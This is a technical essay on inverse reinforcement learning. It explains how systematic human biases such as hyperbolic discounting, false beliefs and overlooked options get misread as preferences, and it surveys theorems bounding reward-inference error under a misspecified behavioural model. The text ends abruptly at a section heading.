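Some uses of a reward function do not require the true one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that, as long as the transitions and the discount factor stay the same, every reward function in the family gives the same difference in value between any two policies. Shaping with the potential h lowers the value of every policy by h(s) at the starting state s, so their order doesn't change. Even log π is enough to find the best policy. This is an important point in favour of IRL, because a system with a correct model of the person's errors could outperform them in a familiar environment without learning what they really want. In all three rows of the table, turning right every morning is the best policy as long as the paths stay where they are.

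The reward functions in the family also agree about the effects of some changes. If the council charges the walker a toll worth 0.5 for turning right, every one of them predicts that right turns will fall to 60%. If the council instead makes the lake twice as attractive, the true reward function predicts 94%, while the one that values only the turns predicts no change, because it gives the lake a value of zero. Rawat and Rust cite Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) for the general finding that important classes of such predictions are robust to the ambiguity while others are sensitive to it. Rolland and colleagues give a condition under which any reward function that fits two agents also yields an optimal policy in a third environment, even though the true reward remains unknown.

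These results assume that the person discounts the future at a constant rate. As Skalse and Abate note, most work in IRL assumes this, although extensive behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically, with a steep drop for any delay and a gentler decline afterwards. Suppose someone multiplies the value of everything after the present step by an extra factor of one half, and the observer knows this exactly. They choose between x now and y one step later, with γ = 0.9, and take x 62% of the time. The observer can conclude that x − 0.45y = 0.5. If y is 1, then x is 0.95, which is slightly better than waiting by the standard of steady discounting, since y is worth 0.9. If y is 2, then x is 1.4, and waiting is clearly better, since y is worth 1.8. The behaviour and the behavioural model are the same in both cases, but the better option is different. If the person discounted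 at a constant rate, taking x 62% of the time would show that x was better.

A system that acts for decades would also change the transitions on which the surviving results depend. Most people go to bed at a reasonable hour, and those who stay up are tired the next day. This behaviour fits a dislike of being tired as well as it fits a liking for early nights. If the system developed a drug that removed the need for sleep, taking it would be optimal under the first reward function but might not be under the second.

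## How a systematic mistake is read as a preference

An observer with a correct model of a person's behaviour can recover at least the part of the reward function that the behaviour reveals. If the model is wrong, the observer can get even that part wrong, and more data may make the estimate worse. Much depends on whether the person's errors cancel out or are consistently in the same direction.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

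The Boltzmann-rational walker from the first example turned right on 69% of mornings, and the observer inferred from this that the lake was worth 2. After 100 mornings, the observer's estimate would typically be off by about 0.24, because the walker would by chance have slipped a little more or less often than usual. After 10,000 mornings, the typical error would be 0.024. The walker still slips on three mornings in ten, but because the observer knows how slips depend on value, the error they cause shrinks with more observations.

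Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, prove that under certain conditions a Bayesian learner's beliefs settle down even when no setting of its model matches the process that produced the data. They settle near the setting with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. This divergence is the average of log(true probability / predicted probability) over the data, so the learner ends up with the best predictor its model allows. If the model includes a reward function, the learner settles on the one that best predicts the person's behaviour, including their errors, and so can treat those errors as preferences.

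The theorem assumes that every observation comes independently from the same distribution, which suits repeated choices in one situation better than choices made over a whole life. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) offers only a preliminary extension to observations from different distributions.

Some wrong assumptions are harmless. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a learner fitting a curve can wrongly assume that measurement errors follow a bell curve and still find the right curve, provided the errors average zero. If the errors consistently lean in one direction, the learner finds the wrong curve, and more data doesn't correct it. Steinhardt, in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, separates this problem, called misspecification, from overfitting, where a learner mistakes noise for a pattern because it has too little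 data, and which more data does correct.

### A preference that reverses

Hyperbolic discounting is a standard example of a bias with a direction. In its simplest form, a person values a reward r at

value = r / (1 + delay)

This person takes 10 now over 15 one step later, because the delayed 15 is worth only 7.5 to them. Five steps earlier, the two rewards were worth 10/6 = 1.67 and 15/7 = 2.14, so the person would have chosen to wait.

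No constant discount factor produces this reversal. When the smaller reward is available immediately, the comparison is 10 against 15γ. Five steps earlier, it is 10γ⁵ against 15γ⁶, which is the same comparison with both sides multiplied by γ⁵. A person therefore waits in both cases if γ is above 2/3, and in neither if it is below.

Suppose the person chooses between these hyperbolic values with Boltzmann noise and β = 1. A learner is given β and the smaller reward's value of 10, but wrongly assumes steady discounting with γ = 0.9. It has to estimate the larger reward's value, y. When the smaller reward is immediate, the person takes it 92% of the time, so the learner solves 2.5 = 10 − 0.9y and gets y ≈ 8.3, which is less than the value of the smaller reward.

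| Choices the learner observes | How often the person takes the smaller reward | Inferred worth of the larger reward (truly 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Up close | 92% | 8.3 |
| Five steps ahead | 38% | 12.0 |
| Equal numbers of both | 92% and 38% | 9.8 |

The learner quickly becomes confident in the wrong value. If the larger reward were worth 15, its true value, the learner's model predicts that the person would take the smaller reward only 3% of the time when it is near. If the larger reward were worth 8.3, the model predicts the observed 92%. Each choice multiplies the odds in favour of 8.3 over 15 by about 20 on average, so after ten typical choices the odds against the true value are about ten trillion to one.

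The answer also depends on which choices the learner sees. *The purpose of an estimator is what it does* (Andrews, Chen and Tecchio, 2025) makes the general point that when an econometric model is wrong and the data could determine its parameters in more than one way, different estimation methods measure different quantities, rather than the same quantity with different precision.

A learner that sees choices made both on the spot and in advance could detect the poor fit, because valuing the larger reward at 9.8 predicts 76% and 66% where the true figures are 92% and 38%. If it keeps the assumption of steady discounting, it can treat the person's patience when choosing in advance as noise, as in the last row of the table, or it can add a preference the person doesn't have. With y = 15, a bonus of 6 for taking the smaller reward on the spot and 1.6 for choosing it in advance reproduces both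 percentages exactly. A system that maximised this reward function would give the person the smaller reward whenever it was available immediately, because it would value that reward at 16 and the larger one at 13.5.

### The doughnut shop and the café

A learner can avoid this if it considers time inconsistency as a possible explanation from the start. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built one that does. Their simulated person chooses actions with Boltzmann noise according to expected utility, which depends on the delay d:

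EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)]

Here U is the utility of an action, and k sets how steeply the person discounts (k = 1 gives the formula above). The person always acts with d = 0, but might predict their own next action a′ in one of two ways. A Naive person assumes that their future self will weigh things as they do today. A Sophisticated person knows that their future self will start again from d = 0 and give full weight to whatever is close.

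In the main scenario, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. She had already ignored a nearer branch of the same shop, so neither preference alone explains her route, but a Naive planner could take it. If the doughnuts are worth 10 and are five steps away, and the café is worth 15 and one step further, Alice sets out for the café and changes her mind at the shop door. Beth has similar tastes but is Sophisticated, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. With these numbers, a one-step detour is worthwhile for her, because the café's discounted value, 15/8 = 1.88, is still higher than the doughnuts', 10/6 = 1.67.

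The algorithm infers the person's utilities, beliefs, discount rate, noise level and type of planning together. It infers from Alice's walk that she is either very erratic or Naive. If she is Naive, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, because she set out for it, but not by enough to resist them. In another test, someone chose doughnuts in two episodes and the café in one, and the algorithm put the probability that this person preferred the café at 59%. A version without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the café visit as noise.

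Evans and colleagues then asked people to judge the same walks. In the first experiment, 120 people saw earlier episodes suggesting that the walker liked the café, and learned that the walker knew the area. They rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation. In the second, 71 people wrote their own explanations without this background. Their three leading explanations for each walk were the same as the algorithm's, and in both sets false beliefs or simple preferences ranked above time inconsistency. In the third, 50 people saw the three episodes, and 54% inferred that the walker preferred the café.

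This last result is weaker than it sounds. The reported margin of 7 percentage points includes an even split, so the result shows that many people do more than count visits, but not that most of them take the temptation into account. Evans and colleagues also want future work to replace the experiments' standard of accuracy, which is human judgement. Finally, their model treats the undiscounted utilities as the person's real preferences. Someone could instead treat what Alice wants at the shop door as her real preference, and say that her mistake was setting out for the café.

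### Work left until the last day

Procrastination shows the same problem over time. Suppose a task costs 1 in effort on the day it is done and brings a reward R the day after. An agent who doesn't discount does the task on the first day if R is more than 1, and otherwise never does it. For a Naive hyperbolic discounter, doing it today is worth −1 + R/2, and doing it tomorrow seems to be worth −1/2 + R/3. If R is between 2 and 3, waiting looks better every day until the last possible day, when the person does the task. A learner that assumes the person acts optimally takes each day of delay as evidence that R is less than 1.

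Steinhardt and Evans simulated a similar case in a 2017 post, *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their procrastinator has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and does it on the last. One learner modelled behaviour as optimal apart from an unknown amount of random noise. After six days it assigned a very high probability to the person not caring about the task. Once the person finished it, this learner inferred that the whole sequence had been very noisy, and its estimate of R went back to roughly where it had started. A learner that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to the person not caring.

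The second learner had help, because the simulation specified how unpleasant the work was. Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, study an observer who sees only when people finish a task and doesn't know how its unpleasantness and benefits vary from day to day. Present bias makes people more likely to finish as the deadline approaches. But Heidhues and Strack prove that any such pattern also fits any other degree of present bias, given a suitable distribution of daily unpleasantness and benefits. The observer therefore can't infer a bias from a late finish without already knowing a good deal about how unpleasant the work is.

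### False beliefs and unfinished plans

People act on what they believe, so a learner that assumes they know everything relevant will mistake the effects of their ignorance for preferences. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes they knew it was closed infers that they wanted a walk. Someone who takes a drug widely known not to work may believe that it works, have picked up the wrong bottle or want the side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference. Similarly, a learner that doesn't account for forgetting might conclude that someone who repeatedly resets their passwords enjoys doing so.

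The opposite error is also possible. If the person has information that the learner lacks, a sensible plan looks irrational, or the person seems to like something they only put up with. Observing the same behaviour again doesn't correct these inferences as long as the learner still lacks that information.

Some gaps between people's behaviour and their preferences close with experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches someone still learning how to get what they want. It models this person either as approaching Boltzmann-rational behaviour or as "no-regret", meaning that their average shortfall per step shrinks towards zero. It proves guarantees for inferring the reward in some of these settings and shows that none is possible in others.

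Long-term plans are hard to recognise from short records. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which this person likes boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A model that includes the plan could score 100%, but small mistakes about the details could easily bring it below 99%, and choosing the more accurate model would then mean choosing the wrong one. The mistake would matter once a short cut to the goal appeared, because the wrong model would predict that the person would carry on with the boring task.

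In practice, the learner may not even have the 100 days. Internet services collect short records of many different people, and even a long record of one person covers mostly what they do online. It might show a student reading course notes every evening but not the exam or the internship that followed.

Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that a person's plan affects the details of their behaviour. Someone studying for an exam reads differently from someone reading for pleasure, so a learner that modelled the goal should predict those details better. They find the objection reasonable but not decisive. Linguists similarly expected language models that represented the tree structure of grammar to predict text better than models that treated it as a plain sequence of words, but in practice the simpler models predicted it better.

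### Options the person never considered

A choice reveals a preference only among the options the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) opens with a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught their eye. They never noticed the cheaper, larger packet beside it. A learner that assumes they saw both infers that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. If the shopper does this every week for a year, their purchases give no evidence of how they compare the two packets, but the learner counts 52 choices for the expensive one and none for the other.

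Freedman and colleagues simulated several versions of this error on small grids, where a person demonstrates a route to a goal past patches of lava. They measured regret as the shortfall from a learner that knew which routes the person could have chosen, rather than from the best possible policy, as elsewhere. Median regret was zero for every version, so the error often made no difference to what the system did.

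In the worst version, however, the average regret was 2.06 and the maximum 24.7. In that version, the best route was not open to the person, and the learner's model left out some of the person's options and included others that the person did not have. In one example, the person had only two bad routes and chose the one with slightly less lava. All the alternatives in the learner's model were shorter and had less lava, so it inferred that the person wanted long routes through lava. Changing just one of these conditions brought the average regret down to 0.23 or to about zero.

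Freedman and colleagues also prove that the error is harmless on average under a symmetry condition. The person must choose the same thing from either set of options, and the learner must be as likely to mistake the first set for the second as the second for the first. This result is too optimistic for the peanuts, because overlooking things leads to errors in one direction. They suggest that learners should err towards assuming that people have many options. That makes the worst version of the error less likely, but the learner in the supermarket goes wrong by assuming one option too many.

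More recently, *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) treats what a person paid attention to as an unknown to estimate from their behaviour, and shows that this approach differs systematically from standard IRL.

### Whether a better learner would notice

A commenter on Steinhardt's post argues that a capable learner would not keep a bad model. A scientist who fits a straight line to data that plainly follow a curve soon tries a curve, and a learner able to do science would do the same. This answers the reversal between 10 and 15 well, since anyone who compares near and distant choices can see that steady discounting fails. Steinhardt similarly proposes trusting an inferred reward function only if it predicts behaviour well across many hypothetical situations, including ones unlike the data.

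Steinhardt and Evans give a case that this test would not catch. Bob is a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if a treatment that always worked were available, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks or thinks he would start again anyway. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts what he will do in a wide range of circumstances, so a learner that revised its model whenever a prediction failed would have no reason to revise this one. Steinhardt and Evans still think a system helping Bob should not offer him cigarettes at random moments, because people who know about addiction can see that he may not value smoking at all.

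### When a known bias helps

A bias can make a person's reward function easier to infer if the learner models the bias correctly. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases by altering parts of the Bellman equation. Some were too optimistic about chance events, for example, and others looked only a few steps ahead. A learner that knew the exact bias then tried to work out which of 64 possible reward functions each person had. For every type of bias except one, which was based on how people perceive gains and losses, the learner did better at some strength of the bias than it did with a perfectly rational person.

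Like noise at a known rate, a known bias can make behaviour vary more with the reward. Suppose the observer knows that the delayed reward is worth either 15 or 25, and the alternative is 10 now. A rational person with γ = 0.9 waits in both cases, so their choice reveals nothing. A hyperbolic discounter without noise takes the 10 if the delayed reward is worth 15 and waits if it is worth 25, so one choice reveals which it is. Chan and colleagues prove that a biased person's behaviour can reveal everything about the reward when a rational person's reveals nothing. A bias can also make behaviour less informative. If the delayed reward were worth either 10.5 or 12, the rational person would take the 10 in the first case and wait in the second, but the hyperbolic discounter would take the 10 in both.

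The same effect appeared in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions. When the simulated driver planned seven steps ahead, the learner typically gave the true reward function a probability of about 25%, no better than a guess. When the driver planned only three steps ahead, the probability rose to about 50%. The far-sighted driver always merged between two other cars, but the short-sighted one drove off the road to overtake if it cared enough about speed.

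The advantage disappears if the learner has the wrong model. When Chan and colleagues' learner treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. It often did much better when it knew the type of bias, even without knowing its strength, although Chan and colleagues concede that benefiting from a bias requires a precise model. All of this evidence comes from simulated people. They chose simulation partly because nobody has independent access to a real person's reward function, so the learner's answer couldn't be checked.

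In the earlier example, assuming the right type of discounting helps even when k is wrong. From choices up close, the learner that assumed steady discounting put the larger reward at 8.3. A learner that assumes hyperbolic discounting puts it at 11.3 if it takes k to be 0.5 instead of 1, and at 22.5 if it takes k to be 2. Both hyperbolic learners correctly rank the larger reward above the smaller one, even though 22.5 is further from the true value of 15 than 8.3 is.

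## How wrong the model can be before the inferred reward fails

A learner can have the wrong model and still draw the right conclusion, as the two learners with the wrong k did. Skalse and Abate doubt that anyone will ever build a behavioural model free of errors, except perhaps in very narrow domains. If they are right, IRL can reveal what people want only when a mostly accurate model leads to a mostly accurate reward function.

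### Which errors make no difference

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare two functions that turn rewards into policies: the learner's behavioural model f and the person's planner p. A person with the true reward function R⋆ follows the policy p(R⋆). Given unlimited data, the learner settles on a reward function R_h that would produce the same policy under its own model, so that f(R_h) = p(R⋆). The model is robust to the planner if R_h is then always equivalent to R⋆. In symbols, for every pair of reward functions,

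if f(R₁) = p(R₂), then R₁ ≡ R₂

The definition also requires that f, if it were correct, would identify the reward up to equivalence, and that the person never follows a policy that f rules out.

Skalse and Abate treat two reward functions as equivalent by a weaker standard if they have the same optimal policies in the given environment, and by a stricter standard if they rank all policies in the same order. The stricter standard matters because an optimiser that can't find the best policy has to choose among the others. Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions meet it exactly when one can be turned into the other by some combination of these changes: potential shaping, multiplying every reward by the same positive number, and redistributing an action's reward among the states it might lead to without changing the expected reward.

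The results for particular models follow from a lemma. If f identifies the reward up to equivalence when it is correct, it is robust to p exactly when

p(R) = f(t(R)) for every R

where t replaces each reward function with an equivalent one. In other words, a person's errors are harmless if they make the person act just as the model expects someone with equivalent wants to act.

### What each standard model tolerates

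Boltzmann rationality tolerates the most. A learner that assumes it finds the right optimal policies if and only if the person gives every action some probability and, in every state,

argmaxₐ π(a|s) = argmaxₐ Q⋆(s, a)

This means the person's most common action has to be the best one. It doesn't matter how often they take it or how they spread their mistakes over the other actions. Suppose a walker takes the best path on 80% of mornings, however much better it is, and otherwise picks another at random. In the original walk, a learner with β = 1 would infer that the lake is worth 2.65, whether its true worth is 2 or 1.2. The advice to turn right would still be correct despite the wrong figure. The condition fails for someone whose most common choice is a mistake, such as the hyperbolic discounter who usually took the smaller reward when it was near.

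By the stricter standard, the Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong value of β. For example, if the walk had a third path, to a marsh the walker hates, the 80% walker would go to the bench and the marsh equally often. The learner would then assign them equal reward, and if the path to the lake flooded, the learner would have no reason to choose the bench over the marsh.

The person's β also has to be the same in every state. Suppose someone makes two separate decisions. The better option is worth 1 more than the other in a decision about money, and 1.5 more in a decision about health. They are careful with money (β = 2) and careless with health (β = 0.5), so they choose the better option 88% of the time for money and 68% of the time for health. A learner that assumes β = 1 for both infers differences of 2 for money and 0.75 for health. It would give up the health gain to get the money gain,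 although the person's own reward function favours the opposite.

The optimality model tolerates no errors at all. It treats the actions a person ever takes in a state as exactly the set of best ones:

{a : π(a|s) > 0} = argmaxₐ Q⋆(s, a)

The optimality model ignores how often someone takes each of several equally good actions, so those frequencies don't affect the inferred reward. But a single left turn in a year would lead the learner to conclude that the bench is as good as the lake. By the stricter standard, the model fails even when it is correct, because optimal behaviour doesn't determine how the remaining policies rank.

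Maximum causal entropy lies between the two. By the stricter standard it tolerates only a wrong α. If the true α is 2 and the learner assumes 1, it infers every reward at half its size, which leaves the order of policies unchanged. By the weaker standard, writing c for the maximum-entropy model, the condition is

p(R) = c(R′) for some R′ with the same optimal policies as R

Skalse and Abate found no intuitive way to describe the planners that meet this condition, but a Boltzmann-rational walker does not meet it. In the original walk, the maximum-entropy model gives extra value to the choice at the second fork, so it always undervalues the lake by log 2, or 0.69. A lake worth 2 still looks better than the bench. But if the lake is worth 1.2, the learner infers a value of 0.51 and recommends the bench, even though turning right is slightly better.

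### A distance between reward functions

A yes-or-no standard can't distinguish a slight error from a disastrous one. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) therefore measures how far apart two reward functions are. Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences, is unsuitable because a harmless change of scale would count as a large error.

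They use a measure called the STARC distance instead. It first replaces each reward function with the smallest one that differs from it only by potential shaping and by moving reward between destinations. It then scales the result to length 1, which gives a standardised reward function s(R), and takes half the Euclidean distance between the two:

d(R₁, R₂) = ½ ‖s(R₁) − s(R₂)‖

For someone who chooses every morning between a lake, a bench and a hill, the first step amounts to subtracting the average reward. If their true rewards are 2, 1 and 0, the two measures compare as follows.

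| Inferred rewards (lake, bench, hill) | Order of the three | Euclidean distance | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 10, 0 | Correct | 20.1 | 0 |
| 2, 0, 1 | Bench and hill swapped | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 0, 1, 2 | Reversed | 2.8 | 1 |

A STARC distance of 0 means that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, and a distance of 1 means that they rank them in the opposite order. The distance also gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case regret from optimising one reward function in place of the other. Under Skalse and Abate's formula, unrelated reward functions are at right angles after standardisation and 0.71 apart. They describe reward functions 0.5 apart as nearly unrelated, but that distance corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, though it is still a large error.

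Almost the same lemma holds here. For Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy, the inferred reward function is always within ε of the true one if and only if p(R) = f(t(R)) for some t that changes any reward function by at most ε. The optimality model again fails for any small ε, because reward functions that differ considerably can have the same optimal policies.

### A discount factor off by 0.01

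In 2023, Skalse and Abate showed that none of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. Their 2024 paper proves that if the discount factor is even slightly wrong, no bound below 0.5 on the STARC distance holds for all reward functions. This contradicts their 2023 presumption that nearly correct values would lead to nearly the right order of policies. The theorem covers every behavioural model that potential shaping leaves unchanged, in any environment where actions affect what happens next.

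The reason is that potential shaping, described earlier as a loan, cancels only at the right discount factor. Suppose someone can walk straight to the station, which is worth 1, or stop at a café on the way. The stop is worth 0.5, and the walk on from the café is worth nothing. With β = 1, they go straight 62% of the time. Their discount factor is 0.91, but the learner assumes 0.9. Their behaviour reveals only the total value of the café route, so a reward of −89.5 for walking to the café and 100 for leaving it fits perfectly. At the assumed discount factor, the total is −89.5 + 0.9 × 100 = 0.5. At the correct one, it is 1.5, which makes the café route appear better than going straight.

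The theorem compares the true and inferred reward functions under a single discount factor. A system that used 0.9 for both inference and planning would still send this person straight to the station. Under the Boltzmann model, planning with the discount factor used for inference always selects the person's most common actions, as long as the environment stays the same. The errors in the discount factor and the inferred reward stop cancelling if someone later corrects the discount factor, or if the system finds a way to put the person in the café without the walk and so collects the 100 for leaving.

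Wrong transition probabilities cause the same difficulty. Skalse and Abate imagine a grid with a slippery floor, where someone who steps right is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. One reward function gives 1 for any movement to the right. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for sliding diagonally right, with the opposite signs for movements to the left. Both give an average of 1 for stepping right, so they produce the same behaviour. On a floor that isn't slippery, the first favours going right and the second favours going left. A learner that wrongly assumes the floor isn't slippery sees the same behaviour in both cases and infers the same reward function, which must be at least 0.5 away from one of the two.

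### Small differences in behaviour

Skalse and Abate also consider planners whose policies are always similar to the model's. They prove that a model tolerates all such planners exactly when reward functions that are far apart always lead to policies that are far apart. No continuous behavioural model, including Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy, has this property for any distance below 1.

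Suppose a Boltzmann-rational walker with β = 1 values the lake 0.01 more than the bench. They choose the lake 50.25% of the time. If they valued the bench 0.01 more instead, they would choose the lake 49.75% of the time. The two reward functions rank the options in opposite orders, but an error of half a percentage point in the model's choice probabilities is enough to make us infer the wrong one.

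Skalse and Abate concede that this example is not very worrying on its own, since few people care so little about everything. But the theorem still applies even if every reward function has the same overall size, because most of that size can come from loans and other terms that don't affect any choice. The preferences that do guide behaviour can then be faint. A preference that barely shows in behaviour also need not mean that the person cares little, since someone who chooses a pension almost at random may have a great deal at stake.

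### A worst case and a bound

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, although they too begin with a negative result. They measure the error in a human model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's action probabilities and the model's, both computed from the same reward function. For any environment with continuous actions, any model and any set of observations, they construct a person whose divergence from the model is arbitrarily small, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half of the largest possible.

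In one example, a person sets a dial anywhere between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ determines whether they like low or high settings. The person is Boltzmann-rational, except that if θ is below 0.001, they enormously overvalue a tiny interval around one setting, say the very top. The interval is so small that their policy hardly changes. But if the only observation is a choice of the top setting, the learner infers that θ is close to 1 when it is close to 0.

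Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the bias has to fall exactly on the observed actions. The data also have to be very unusual, with the top setting as the most likely single choice but almost no choices in the interval around it.

Their main theorem rules out such cases with two assumptions. One is that a single value of θ fits the data best. The other is strong log-concavity, which requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards as θ changes, everywhere by at least some amount c. Roughly, once a rising reward has made an action less attractive, a further rise can't make it attractive again. If θ⋆ is the true parameter and θ_h the inferred one, the average squared error satisfies

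E‖θ_h − θ⋆‖² ≤ (2/c) × (average divergence over the states the person visits)

Suppose the lake in the original walk is worth 2, and habit makes the walker act as if turning right were worth an extra 0.3. They turn right 75% of the time instead of 69%, so a learner that doesn't account for the habit infers that the lake is worth 2.33. The divergence is about 0.009. If the lake must be worth between 0 and 4, c is about 0.04, and the theorem limits the error to at most 0.67. The actual error is 0.33.

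Log-concavity can fail without any contrived bias. Hong and colleagues give an example on a 3 × 3 grid where going up is best if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

They also bound the divergence that results from particular errors. If the person discounts by γ⋆ and the learner assumes γ̃, with |A| actions and no reward larger than R_max, the divergence is at most

2|A|R_max |γ̃ − γ⋆| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ⋆))

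This limit is proportional to the error in the discount factor, but the constant can be very large. With five actions, rewards up to 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the limit is 500. The hyperbolic discounter who misled the learner about the larger reward had a divergence of only about 3, so a limit of 500 does not rule out a similar failure.

The learner also cannot measure the divergence from its data, because the theorem compares the person with the model at the true reward function, which the learner does not know. The learner that undervalued the larger reward predicted the person's choices up close exactly, and its divergence of 3 can be calculated only by someone who knows that reward's true value.

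### Experiments with simulated biases and ten people

In 2022, Hong and colleagues tested whether the reward error stays small when biases are natural rather than adversarial. Their simplest experiments used three 8 × 4 grids with a goal worth 3, a nearer waypoint worth 1, and lava worth nothing. Simulated people had a 30% chance of slipping in a direction they didn't choose. The learner had to infer only the goal's value, from 64 possibilities between 1 and 4. Some simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping and headed for the goal too readily. Others discounted the future too steeply and settled for the waypoint. For both biases, the reward error rose less than proportionally with the divergence, and small divergences led to small errors.

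A second set of experiments uses Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner uses 10,000 observations to infer where the pad is, and the researchers repeat each test on ten datasets. One simulated player misjudges how strongly the engines push sideways, and another is only partly trained. The results follow the same pattern.

For the human test, ten people played a version with simpler controls, and the researchers trained a program to imitate their pooled play. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before reaching a pad off to one side. The researchers then gave the learner a series of models that mixed this imitation with a near-optimal player in different proportions. The error in the inferred position of the pad shrank as the imitation's share grew, and there was no sign that a small error in the model caused a large error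 in the reward.

This is encouraging, but the test was easy. Every model in the series was a blend that already contained the correct human policy, whereas a psychologist's model may be wrong in a way that more effort doesn't correct. The learner also had to find only one number, and it was given the information that the players wanted to land on the pad.

### How both results can hold

Skalse and Abate require a guarantee that covers every reward function, so a single counterexample defeats it, as they point out. They criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming a unique best reward function, leaving log-concavity largely unexamined and measuring errors by Euclidean distance. Hong and colleagues list similar limitations. These assumptions also explain why the experiments by Hong and colleagues went well.

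In the café example, the learner went wrong because it could assign a reward of 100 to leaving the café. If it knew that leaving was worth nothing, it would correctly infer that the stop was worth 0.5, even with the wrong discount factor. If it knew only that every reward lay between −10 and 10, the remaining error would be at most 0.1, too little to change the recommendation. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible reward functions can remove their counterexamples, if the true one remains among them. They also outline a probabilistic version, in which the true reward function has, say, a 95% chance of being in a restricted set. If the learner chooses only from that set, a guarantee for the set holds with at least 95% probability.

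A programmer can write down such a set for landing a spacecraft, but nobody knows how to write one for everything a person cares about over a lifetime without leaving something out. Limits on the size of rewards also help less as the horizon grows. A reward 100 steps away counts for 2.8 times as much at a discount factor of 0.99 as at 0.98, so a small error about a person's patience can greatly change how a long-term plan weighs the present against the future.

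### Guarantees since 2025

Later work has mostly added positive results that depend on some restriction of this kind. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves that the reward error is at most a constant times the policy error if the learner adds a suitably curved penalty on reward functions. The penalty picks out one reward function from the many that fit. The theorem shows that this choice is stable, but not that the chosen reward function is the person's own. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* bounds the reward error once someone has fixed a weighted average of the rewards in each state. The bound covers errors from estimating the policy and the values of actions, and it grows with 1/(1 − γ).

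*Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) needs no such choice but proves a weaker result. If the learner's estimates of the transitions and the policy are slightly wrong, every reward function that fits the true problem is close to one that fits the estimated problem. Other reward functions that fit the estimated problem may be far from the true one, and nothing ensures that the learner picks a close one.

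Errors about the environment may be easier to control when people compare pieces of behaviour instead of demonstrating it. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies a learner that can't see the full state and has an inexact model of how it changes. With suitable tuning, the resulting bias shrinks with the square root of the learner's average error about the state, so cutting that error to a quarter halves the bias.

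*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) says that inferring rewards from behaviour can be "highly brittle to model misspecification", citing Hong and colleagues and earlier work by Skalse and Abate. It concludes that methods using behaviour alone must rely on strong assumptions about how rewards lead to actions.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states one such assumption explicitly, that in every environment considered, the expert acts as a model-perfect agent would with a single, slightly different reward function. Moving to a new environment then adds only the expert's shortfall to the learner's error. An expert with the wrong β meets this condition if the mismatch is small, because the mismatch only rescales the reward. The condition is close to p(R) = f(t(R)), but the same t(R) must also work in every environment. A hyperbolic discounter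 would not meet it, because explaining that person's choices with steady discounting took a different bonus for the smaller reward at each delay, and an environment with other delays would need other bonuses.

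## Why behaviour fits every reward function when the planner is unknown

Every guarantee so far depends on a behavioural model that is right or nearly right. Without one, a learner might try to infer both the planner and the reward function from the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this cannot succeed without further assumptions, because any behaviour is compatible with any reward function. They also argue that preferring simple explanations, the usual remedy when many theories fit the data, does not help. The first claim has a one-line proof. The second is only partly proved, and most of the disagreement is about the part that remains conjecture.

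### The theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner knows the environment and the person's entire policy π, as in Christiano's lookup table, so further observation would teach it nothing. The policy picks one action in each state, but a state can include the full history, so the person's behaviour may still change with experience. Rewards lie between −1 and 1. A planner p can be any function from reward functions to policies, and a planner and reward function (p, R) are compatible with the person's behaviour if p(R) = π.

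Theorem 1: for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

To prove it, let p be the planner that produces π for every reward function, including R. The theorem also has a second part, which is true by definition: if a planner can produce π at all, some reward function makes it do so. Behaviour therefore puts no restriction on R and almost none on p.

The theorem still holds if we exclude planners that ignore their reward function, on the grounds that they are not really planners. Suppose a planner acts optimally for every reward function except R, and produces π for R. Its output depends on the reward function, and R is still compatible with π.

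### Five explanations of a lie-in

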